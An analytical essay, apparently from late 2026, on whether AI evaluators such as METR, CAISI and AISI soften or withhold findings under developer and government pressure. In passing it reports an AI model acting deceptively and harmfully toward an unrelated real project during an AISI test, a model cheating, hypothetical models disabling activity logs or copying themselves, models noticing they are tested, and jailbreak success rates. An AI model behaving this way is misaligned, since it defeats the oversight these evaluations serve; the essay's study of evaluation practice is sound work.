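|---|---|---|
| Error | The developer has evidence that a statement is false or misleading | Check the evidence, then correct the statement and anything that rests on it |
| Secret | The agreement protects the information, and publishing it would do real commercial or legal harm | Remove as little as possible and describe what is missing |
| Hazard | The passage would help someone cause harm | Remove the dangerous detail but keep the finding |
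| Embarrassment | The developer's main objection is to how it looks, including most requests about tone and emphasis | Refuse, or accept it and count it |

Many requests will fit two rows of the table, and developers will rarely say they want a passage cut because it embarrasses them. Evaluators can usefully ask whether the developer would have requested the same cut if the passage had been flattering.

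The gpt-oss edit is an example. As far as METR's footnote shows, OpenAI did not dispute the comparison's accuracy, so the comparison was not an error. Describing how two versions of a paper differed on criteria would hardly help an attacker, so it was probably not a hazard. OpenAI's stated reason would classify it as a secret. But the comparison supported METR's main remaining complaint, so OpenAI may also have found it embarrassing.

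If OpenAI consistently kept its drafts confidential, it would have removed a flattering comparison as well. But it let the published review mention that an early draft of the paper contained preliminary results for another model, o4-mini, and that an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers covered a topic that the final version left out. Those statements may have been less sensitive, or already public, so this is only a hint that OpenAI applied its rule more strictly to the awkward passage.

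The log entry could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | Comparison of the published paper with an earlier draft, in the discussion of capability criteria |
| Request | Remove the comparison |
| Reason given | The content of pre-release drafts is confidential |
| Kind | Secret, possibly also embarrassment |
| Decision | Accepted, with a footnote |
| Effect | Conclusion unchanged, but readers have less evidence for it |

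METR's footnote already contains most of this. A fuller statement would include how many smaller changes OpenAI had asked for, and whether the missing comparison strengthened the criticism or only illustrated it. OpenAI might object that even these details hint at the draft's content, so evaluators should have the right to publish such a statement written into the contract before work starts.

### Why unchanged conclusions prove little

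When an evaluator writes that its conclusions did not change during the review, it is comparing the published report with the draft it sent. An evaluator that knows the developer's lawyers will read that draft may have softened it already, and if it anticipated every objection, it could truthfully report no changes. Suppose an evaluator has 20 criticisms, drops six while writing because they would start an argument, and removes one more at the developer's request. Its log of the review would show one deletion out of 14, although readers have lost seven criticisms out of 20.

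The Hugging Face footnote is direct evidence that such considerations can affect a report before the developer comments, since the investigators mention drafting as well as editing and redaction. It does not show how much they held back or whether these considerations changed any conclusion.

METR replies that developers should be able to share technical details without the evaluator passing them on. It had an informal understanding with both Anthropic, over the sabotage report, and OpenAI, over GPT-5.6 Sol, that reviewers would check only for confidential material. It also argues that testing these arrangements informally is a worthwhile step.

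Evaluators could fairly add that review by a well-informed reader improves a draft. An evaluator who expects OpenAI's engineers to check every number will drop claims that would not hold up, and this does not necessarily soften the report. METR has also published serious criticism under these conditions, including its May 2026 judgment that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

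This is a reasonable defence of METR's main conclusions, which an evaluator could hardly reverse without its own staff noticing. It is less convincing for emphasis, examples and secondary criticisms, which an author can tone down without feeling dishonest. A private list of findings, like the one an evaluator could use to estimate how much it publishes, would reduce the problem. If the staff who ran the tests wrote the list before anyone started drafting, it could include criticisms that the evaluator dropped before the developer saw a draft.

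## Reporting on domestic models from inside a government institute

METR can decide what to publish after the developer has commented. Staff at a government institute also need their government's consent to publish, so they can face pressure from both the developer and the government when they test a model made in their own country.

CAISI and AISI face pressure from both developers and their own governments. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, so both have the same reason as METR not to offend developers, who can refuse to supply the next model if they dislike a report. Ministers, or in the United States cabinet secretaries and White House officials, influence the institute's budget and the choice of its director, and they may want the national AI industry to beat its foreign rivals. They may also be able to stop a report.

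| Institute and developer | Could the developer refuse early access? | Would ministers want the developer to win? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes | Usually |
| CAISI testing DeepSeek's downloadable models | Not once the weights are public | No |
| AISI testing OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes | Mainly if it might invest in Britain |
| AISI testing Google DeepMind | Yes | More so, because it is based in London |

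If CAISI publishes little about American models, the reason could be either the developers' influence or the government's interest in defending American companies. AISI's reports on American models are better evidence about developers' influence, since British ministers have less reason to defend an American company.

### CAISI's mandate and agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025 and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk.

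By November 2026 the centre had another name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. The centre is the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

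These duties are hard to combine, because the same small office has to look for dangerous abilities in American models and help their developers compete abroad. The mandate covers the capabilities of American and foreign systems, but it mentions backdoors and malign influence only in adversaries' systems.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more explicit about China, directing CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how far they censor answers or repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI's mandate contains no matching instruction to publish evaluations of American models. Stated policy therefore explains some of the imbalance in its publications, without any need to assume a hidden threat.

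CAISI gets early access to American models through agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, and Tom's Hardware identifies those partnerships as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

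The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. This is more access than outside testers usually get. NIST did not say in its announcement whether developers may review CAISI's reports or block them.

### What CAISI has published

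NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had "completed more than 40" evaluations, some of them of models that were still unreleased. Other writers have turned this into a claim about publication. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits CAISI with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". The public record is much shorter:

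| Published | Model | Developer's country | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | United States | Joint report with the UK institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | United States | Joint report with the UK institute |
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Four American models for comparison |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Includes results on censorship |
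| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Three American models for comparison |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Finished on July 8 |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Joint report with AISI; the leading American models are unnamed |
| After mid-August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Listed by NIST without a date |

The table covers reports on particular models and leaves out CAISI's guidance and research on methods. It may be incomplete, because NIST omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report from its news list.

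Five of these reports had appeared by the time NIST gave its figure of more than 40 evaluations, so the public share would be at most one in eight. NIST's wording may imply that it counted only tests done under its agreements with developers. If so, the reports on Chinese models should be excluded, which leaves two public reports for more than 40 evaluations. The comparison is rough because one report can cover several models.

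Both reports on American models date from before the 2025 name change, and NIST lists them as joint pre-deployment evaluations. In the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes found that people could routinely get around the model's built-in safeguards with known techniques, though they added that other AI systems had the same weakness. Anthropic was a voluntary partner at the time and remained one, so a government institute can publish a named American company's failing and still keep its access.

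Since then, CAISI's published results for American models have appeared inside reports on Chinese ones. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored GPT-5.5 at 71% on difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated 32% for the DeepSeek model. That is a healthy lead in a race with China, but a bank worried about hackers would want to know whether GPT-5.5's safeguards stop criminals from using that skill. The evaluation did not test this.

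Lutnick used the earlier DeepSeek report to promote American products. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI had found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past safeguards). The difference is large and useful, but a company choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would need a separate figure for each, and NIST's summary gives only the combined one.

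There is little sign that CAISI's staff distort results to please ministers. In September 2025 they found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. By May 2026 they were reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. They had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so they could not choose the ones on which American models did best.

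The GLM-5.2 report was awkward for American industry too. CAISI (2026) judged the model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This implies an American lead of about six months overall and four in cyber. In May, CAISI had estimated the lead at about eight months. The methods differ somewhat, but staff who wanted to flatter American industry would hardly have stressed these comparisons.

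The more serious gap is in which models CAISI reports on. It has published a good deal about how GLM-5.2 handles dangerous requests, but it has published no comparable report on a new American model since 2024, although it has tested many. Developers' wishes and government policy could both contribute, and so could the fact that testing a model with public weights requires no confidentiality agreement.

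### A director removed and a page taken down

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. Accounts of why differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the removal four days into his tenure and notes that people attributed it partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company.

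If the Post was right, the White House was in a dispute with one American developer, Anthropic, rather than protecting the national industry as a whole. It had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. CAISI's staff could reasonably conclude that a favourable report on Anthropic might also displease the government. Political pressure can therefore push a report in either direction, depending on the company, whereas a developer's pressure nearly always favours the developer.

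Later in the spring, the Commerce Department took down the web page describing the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The removal hid little about the agreements, which seem to have stayed in force, because the companies had already announced their cooperation. But NIST had also stated on that page how many evaluations CAISI had completed, and outsiders need that number to work out how much CAISI has left unpublished.

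### The June order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) summarises the parts that affect CAISI. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was not one of the three agencies in charge.

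A week later, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and said the pause would last while the government carried out the executive order. It named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Transformer later wrote, without citing a source, that the administration had "stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessment reports".

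Most other accounts, including the letters from members of Congress, are based on these two articles. The order does not appear to be public, so its exact scope is unknown. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the order.

Nothing in the reporting suggests that a developer asked for the pause. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. Some officials thought the executive order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between departments may have contributed. On the available evidence, the pause was the government's decision, and METR's remedies for developers' interference, such as a fixed comment period, would not have prevented it.

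### The government's reasons

According to the Journal, officials worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason for secrecy, because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, or which safeguard is easiest to defeat. The government may also want to use a newly discovered weakness, or repair its own networks, before others hear of it. CAISI tests some models with their safeguards removed, and a precise account of what those versions can do might encourage someone to steal one.

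Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this. In his letter, he praised the NSA's expertise and warned of foreign adversaries stealing American technology. But he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and keep developers away from unsafe Chinese models.

The security argument is strong for methods but weaker for summary results, because governments have published such results without obvious harm. In the spring of 2026, AISI released its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that worried American officials. According to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in three of ten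 attempts. Publishing these results showed defenders that such attacks were now possible but revealed very little about how to carry one out.

Moving the work to other agencies also has drawbacks. The Brennan Center points out that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the classified tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. If the classified process misses something, outside researchers will have no published results to check against their own.

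### Publication after the order

CAISI kept publishing assessments of Chinese models. It published its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's story, and its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 on July 23. Either the pause never covered Chinese models or officials soon made exceptions for them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes some alarming information about American models. It used the same simulated network as AISI's test of Mythos Preview, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, tested with their safeguards disabled, reached 28.5. On a set of 41 real software flaws, those American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

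The institutes presented these figures as evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind, a fair conclusion in a report about that model, but they did not name the leading American models. AISI had named Mythos Preview when it published results on the same exercise a few months earlier, and CAISI had named its American comparison models in May. The institutes may have left the names out for security, because their agreements with developers required it, or to spare American companies, but readers cannot tell which from the report. Without the names, nobody can use the report to press a particular developer about its safeguards.

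Fall resigned as CAISI's director three days before the Kimi K3 report appeared. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, reported that Fall had held the post for about three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting director. The article gives no reason for the resignation.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their offensive cyber abilities, then lifted the controls about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may well have thought so, but the public heard its verdict from the company that benefited from it, without the test results or any reservations the researchers may have had.

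A ban on publication can help developers even if none of them asked for it, because the institute's staff can't correct a developer that quotes their findings selectively. An access agreement could prevent this by barring the developer from quoting the findings unless the institute is also allowed to publish them.

### What members of Congress asked

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why CAISI had taken down documents about its agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports. Khanna wrote in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. He wanted answers by September 1, but no reply appears to have been published.

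Khanna complained mainly that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although this was one of its tasks under the Action Plan. The complaint seems justified. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, and the main findings of its later reports include nothing similar. But the June order can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI had already left censorship out of its May 1 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It may have dropped the subject because its staff had more urgent things to test.

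Budd and Khanna both defended CAISI largely by pointing to its work on Chinese models. That is a sensible way to win support in Washington, but it means CAISI can satisfy many of its supporters without publishing a report on an American company. Khanna did not ask how many evaluations of American models CAISI had finished since June, or how many of them its staff had wanted to publish. Lutnick could have answered both questions without revealing any test results.

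### CAISI at the end of 2026

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, describes a centre with no permanent director and an uncertain chain of command. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, which suggests they thought a penalty for talking was possible.

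The centre is still publishing on foreign models and on methods, so the story's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping. NIST's list in early December included the GLM-5.3 report, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 2027. The list included no new evaluation of an American model.

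The centre's small size adds to the political pressure, because it can't easily risk a quarrel with the officials who request its budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget by the Associated Press's estimate. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a loan from another government fund, and reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff.

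A House committee approved a bill in June that would make the centre permanent by writing it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A statute would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish, but officials could still withhold its reports unless the law also gave it a right to publish.

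### AISI's change of mission and its memoranda

The British institute has more money and staff, and it publishes more about American models. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the subjects on which AISI would criticise developers, but those subjects still include the dangerous capabilities that matter most in testing frontier models.

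AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow. On the day of the name change, the government announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed another with OpenAI in July 2025, which covered both sharing technical information with AISI and exploring investment in British data centres. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, alongside a separate memorandum on joint safety research with AISI.

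A memorandum of this kind does not normally create legal obligations, so each company can still decide what to share. The agreements also cover both testing and investment. If AISI published a damning report on OpenAI, the company could limit AISI's access, and ministers might worry about losing a data centre. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Still, AISI would be better protected if different officials negotiated testing and investment in separate documents.

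The institute relied on developers to give it access voluntarily, and in May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some had not let the institute test their models before release. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested and those it had failed to get access to, and to name any developer that had refused. Two months later, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Kyle later spoke of making the companies' voluntary commitments binding and giving the institute more independence from ministers. But in the summer of 2026 Transformer still described AISI as lacking direct regulatory powers.

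Developers are free to withhold their models, and Semafor reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest one to a leading British institute, presumably AISI, in September 2026. If it was AISI, even a well-funded government institute with a good technical reputation can lose early access to one of the world's most important models, and a larger budget would not restore it.

### What AISI chooses to publish

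In its 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, AISI said it would release selected results, subject to limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It also said that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. The policy makes clear that reporting will be incomplete, but it leaves AISI free to choose what to release, and either a developer or a minister could influence that choice.

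The institute's early reports withheld developers' names. In May 2024 it published results for five models, identified only by colours such as Red and Purple, and reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Readers learned that the industry had a problem, but customers could not tell which products to avoid, and no developer had to answer for its result.

UK AISI has since become more willing to name models. It reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The results were hardly an accusation, because Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos Preview was dangerously good at hacking. AISI also publishes results on its website from the same kinds of cyber test for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Using similar tests for foreign and partner models makes it harder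 to argue that AISI is stricter with one group than the other.

Many of AISI's findings reach the public in developers' system cards. Transformer notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is good evidence that AISI gives developers unwelcome findings in private and that developers sometimes disclose them. It is weaker evidence about what AISI would publish on its own, because the developer writes the card and can describe a vulnerability alongside its fix.

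### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

AISI's most candid publication about a partner's model, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes an incident during one of AISI's own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during a cybersecurity exercise and acted harmfully and deceptively towards a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI said that no harm resulted.

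AISI had run the exercise with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and could have blamed the test conditions, but it replayed the situation to find out why the model had behaved as it did. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The behaviour is therefore harder to excuse as a misunderstanding about what was real. AISI also reported that newer Claude models attacked less, which favoured Anthropic, but qualified this result by noting that they more often said they were being tested.

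AISI was candid here. It named the company and the model, described misconduct as well as capability, and published a replay experiment that made the model look worse. An institute softening its findings could have left that experiment out.

However, AISI had unusual reasons to be open. The incident happened in its own test and affected outsiders, so AISI had to account for its precautions. Keeping quiet was also risky, because the project's developers could have gone public first. An ordinary finding, such as a safeguard that fails in 30% of attempts, affects nobody outside the laboratory, and AISI could leave it out without anyone noticing.

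Anthropic also published its own assessment of the incident in October, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI was therefore not contradicting its partner, just as METR was not contradicting OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

The timing makes the case harder to interpret. If Semafor's report concerns AISI, Anthropic had already declined to submit its latest model when AISI published. AISI may then have had less access to lose, or more reason to be careful if it hoped to regain access. Nothing public shows whether the July incident affected Anthropic's decision.

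The incident also reveals almost nothing about British ministers, who lose little when a British institute criticises an American company such as Anthropic. A similar report on a Google DeepMind model would reveal more, because the company is the nearest thing Britain has to a national champion in frontier AI.

### Reporting under both pressures

Staff at an institute can make interference easier to see by keeping a public register of completed evaluations. An entry needs only the developer, the month of the test, whether a report exists, and who decided to withhold or cut it. For an unreleased model, the entry can wait until the launch. An invented register might look like this:

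| Developer | Tested | Public report | Who asked for the omission, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company A | March | Yes, with two passages removed | The developer, to protect details of the model's design |
| Domestic company B | April | No | The minister's office, for national security |
| Domestic company C | April | No | The institute, because the results were inconclusive |
| Foreign company D | May | Yes, in full | Nobody |

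Readers can't distinguish these cases if they see only a total, such as "more than 40 completed". With the register, a legislator would know to question the minister about company B but not company C. An institute that wrote "the developer" in every row would also have a good argument for renegotiating its access agreements.

The register would not reveal a report that staff softened before anyone asked them to. A minister who can stop a report can probably stop a register too, so the register would need to exist before the first awkward case, ideally as a condition of the institute's funding. The minister would then have to abolish an established public record, which people would notice.

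Staff can also set rules for reports in advance. CAISI already commits to its benchmarks before it sees the results. It could also commit to publishing a short summary for every model above a certain capability level, whatever its country of origin, a fixed number of days after the model's release. The summary could give the results for dangerous capabilities and safeguards but leave out the methods, which would meet most of the security objections. Exceptions would still be necessary, but someone would have to request each one and give a reason.

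Joint testing with another country's institute offers some protection against a government that wants to block its own institute's report. If CAISI and AISI both test an American model and the White House blocks CAISI's report, AISI may still be able to publish. This works only if their agreement lets each institute publish its own results without the other's consent. Joint testing offers little protection against developers, since the same company gives both institutes access to the model and can refuse both. An American administration could also press the British government to block AISI's report, and the British government may care more about good relations with Washington than about one technical report.

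Some findings have to stay secret, and a civil servant can't publish them against orders as an independent evaluator might. Staff can still write a classified report that is as blunt as the evidence warrants, with the main conclusion on the first page, and send it to every official entitled to read it. That would not inform the public, but a minister could not later claim that nobody had given a clear warning.

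## Judging whether a published report was softened or findings withheld

Readers of an evaluation report rarely see the drafts, the contract or the developer's comments. They can still look for signs that the evaluator softened or withheld findings, first in what the report discloses about the test and then through comparisons that take more work. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so readers need to know what evidence would show which explanation is right.

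### What the evaluator discloses

ISED, the Canadian industry department that houses the country's AI safety institute, sets out a minimum in its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?* Evaluators should explain what they wanted to find out, how they ran the test, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and what conflicts of interest they may have. The guide covers the evaluator's relationship with the developer, but not specifically whether the developer read, edited or approved the text. The AI Evaluator Forum comes closer by asking evaluators inside companies to disclose the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation.

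| What to check | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator does not identify the version it tested | An oversight | The developer's system card names the version, or the evaluator answers when asked |
| Time | No dates or testing budget | The evaluator had all the time it needed | Results had stopped changing well before the test ended |
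| Review | No mention of whether the developer read the draft | The developer had no right to read it | The evaluator confirms this, and the developer's own account agrees |
| Removals | Gaps, with no word on whether they matter | The missing material has no bearing on risk | An independent person who has seen the material confirms it |
| Interests | No mention of fees, free usage or hopes of future access | The evaluator has none | Its funding page and its other reports |

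Many omissions are oversights. METR did not make clear in its GPT-5 evaluation which version of the model it had tested. When a reader asked about this on LessWrong, Sato agreed that METR should have specified the version and pointed out that OpenAI's system card was clearer. METR can't have been protecting OpenAI, since OpenAI itself had published the missing fact. But few readers would look in forum comments for such details, or for Sato's list of the redactions.

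AISI advises readers to always interpret an estimate of a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget used in testing, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If the evaluator doesn't report the budget, a reader can't tell whether a low estimate reflects a weak model or a low-budget test.

More detailed advice came in July 2026 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include Britain and the United States. Its *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers. It recommends that evaluators experiment with prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, and that they record any changes they make to the test as they go, with the reason for each and its effect. If a report shows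 no sign of such work, a low score is weak evidence of safety. The evaluator may have lacked money, or may have preferred a test unlikely to embarrass the developer. One way to tell is to check whether it tested other companies' models more thoroughly.

The network's document leaves out the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with softened wording.

Redactions are harder to judge because readers can badly need information that a developer sincerely considers secret. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. ISED's guide offers a rough way to sort redactions. It recommends withholding dangerous test questions, methods of getting past safeguards, and questions that future models might train on. All of these concern the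 design of a test, so a missing failure rate needs more explanation than a missing prompt.

Sometimes a result is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommend that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors attest that redactions are reasonable. Such a statement is more convincing if the signer does not depend on the same developer for access to its next model.

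### The developer's summary of the same test

Developers often describe outside tests in their system cards, so for some tests both the developer and the evaluator have published an account. METR notes that the cards contain additional discussion of its evaluations. A reader can list the evaluator's main findings, look for each one in the card, and note where the developer left it out, weakened it or dropped a caveat.

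This comparison is mainly a check on the developer. If the evaluator's account is harsher than the developer's, the developer may have softened the result, and the evaluator evidently did not soften its own account to match. For example, METR remarked that "roughly two" would have described Anthropic's speed-up better than "not yet by a factor of 2".

The reverse case raises more doubt about the evaluator. Suppose a system card mentions that the model tried to copy itself to another server, but the evaluator's report on the same model does not. The developer may have discovered this alone after the evaluator had finished, unless the card credits the evaluator with the discovery. Even then, the contract may have reserved the announcement for the developer, or the evaluator may have planned a separate paper. A reader can reasonably ask the evaluator which it was, and a refusal that cites the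 contract is also informative.

Readers can't make the comparison if the developer doesn't name its testers. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Keeping all testers anonymous could protect them from hackers or public pressure, but naming only those who praised the model would be harder to defend.

### The conclusions and the numbers

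*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how measured results, such as benchmark scores, become claims about capability or remaining risk in system cards and safety frameworks. Evaluators also make such claims whenever they summarize their results, and readers can check the wording against the numbers if the report includes them.

In the invented case of the model that disabled its activity log in 14 of 50 tasks, the softened report mentioned only "some inconsistencies in logging behaviour". The evaluator could reply that 50 tasks are too few to support a stronger statement. A confidence interval, which ISED recommends for almost every evaluation, helps to check that claim. For 14 failures in 50, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 42%. Even at the low end, the model disables its log in about one task in six, so the small sample does not justify such vague wording.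 For two failures in 50, the interval would run from about 1% to 13%, and cautious wording would be fair.

Uneven caution is another sign. Suppose the evaluator writes that the model's safeguards "are robust" because it refused 47 of 50 dangerous requests, but that it "may in some settings" conceal its actions, because of those 14 tasks. Both samples are the same size, yet only the unwelcome result is hedged. If the evaluator had doubts about how it scored the logging test, it should have included them in the description of the method. A reader who finds no such doubts there has some reason to suspect the wording.

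Evaluators find it harder to reach a lenient conclusion if they have said in advance what a bad result would be. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR and SecureBio, ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would overturn the report's conclusions, and whether the testers registered those conditions beforehand. They also ask how much time the testers had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the developers' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can ask an outside evaluator the same questions.

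An evaluator that reports no disagreement may have a small team that agreed. If a second evaluator with similar access reached a different conclusion, or a former employee describes an argument, it seems more likely that the report left disagreement out.

### METR's reports with and without company involvement

If METR softens reports to protect its access, those it writes in partnership with a developer should be milder than those it writes alone. As of November 2026, its list of evaluation reports has 12 written in partnership and three written alone.

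To compare them, someone would have to class each report as favourable or unfavourable to the developer, preferably from copies with the names and the notes on access blacked out. Suppose this reader found all three independent reports unfavourable, and three of the 12 partnership reports. If company involvement made no difference, the chance that the six unfavourable reports would happen to include all three independent ones is

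C(6,3) / C(15,3) = 20 / 455 ≈ 0.044

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k reports from n. The result is a one-sided exact probability just below the conventional 5% threshold, but reading one report differently could easily change it.

| Independent reports found unfavourable | Partnership reports found unfavourable | Probability if involvement made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 0.002 |
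| 3 of 3 | 3 of 12 | 0.044 |
| 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 | 0.077 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 12 | 0.24 |

Even the most lopsided split would not show that access caused it. The three independent reports all cover Chinese models with public weights and date from February to June 2025. METR could have been harsher on those models because they had weaker safeguards, or easier on them because they were less capable. Comparing the US institute's reports would raise the same problem, since recent entries on NIST's list also cover Chinese models.

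Independent evaluators may also exaggerate. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic findings because these appeal to the media and to founders. A gap between the two groups of reports could therefore mean that the independent ones were too harsh.

The sample is also far too small. Suppose evaluators were unfavourable in half of their independent reports but only a quarter of their partnership reports, which would be a very large effect. A researcher would need nearly 60 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and METR has published 15 reports in three and a half years.

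Comparing two reports on the same model would remove most of these problems. METR could write the second one without OpenAI's approval by retesting the public model. Readers who did not know which report was which could then rate how serious each one made the problem sound. A different team should write the second report, because the original authors might repeat phrases OpenAI had already approved.

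### Missing reports

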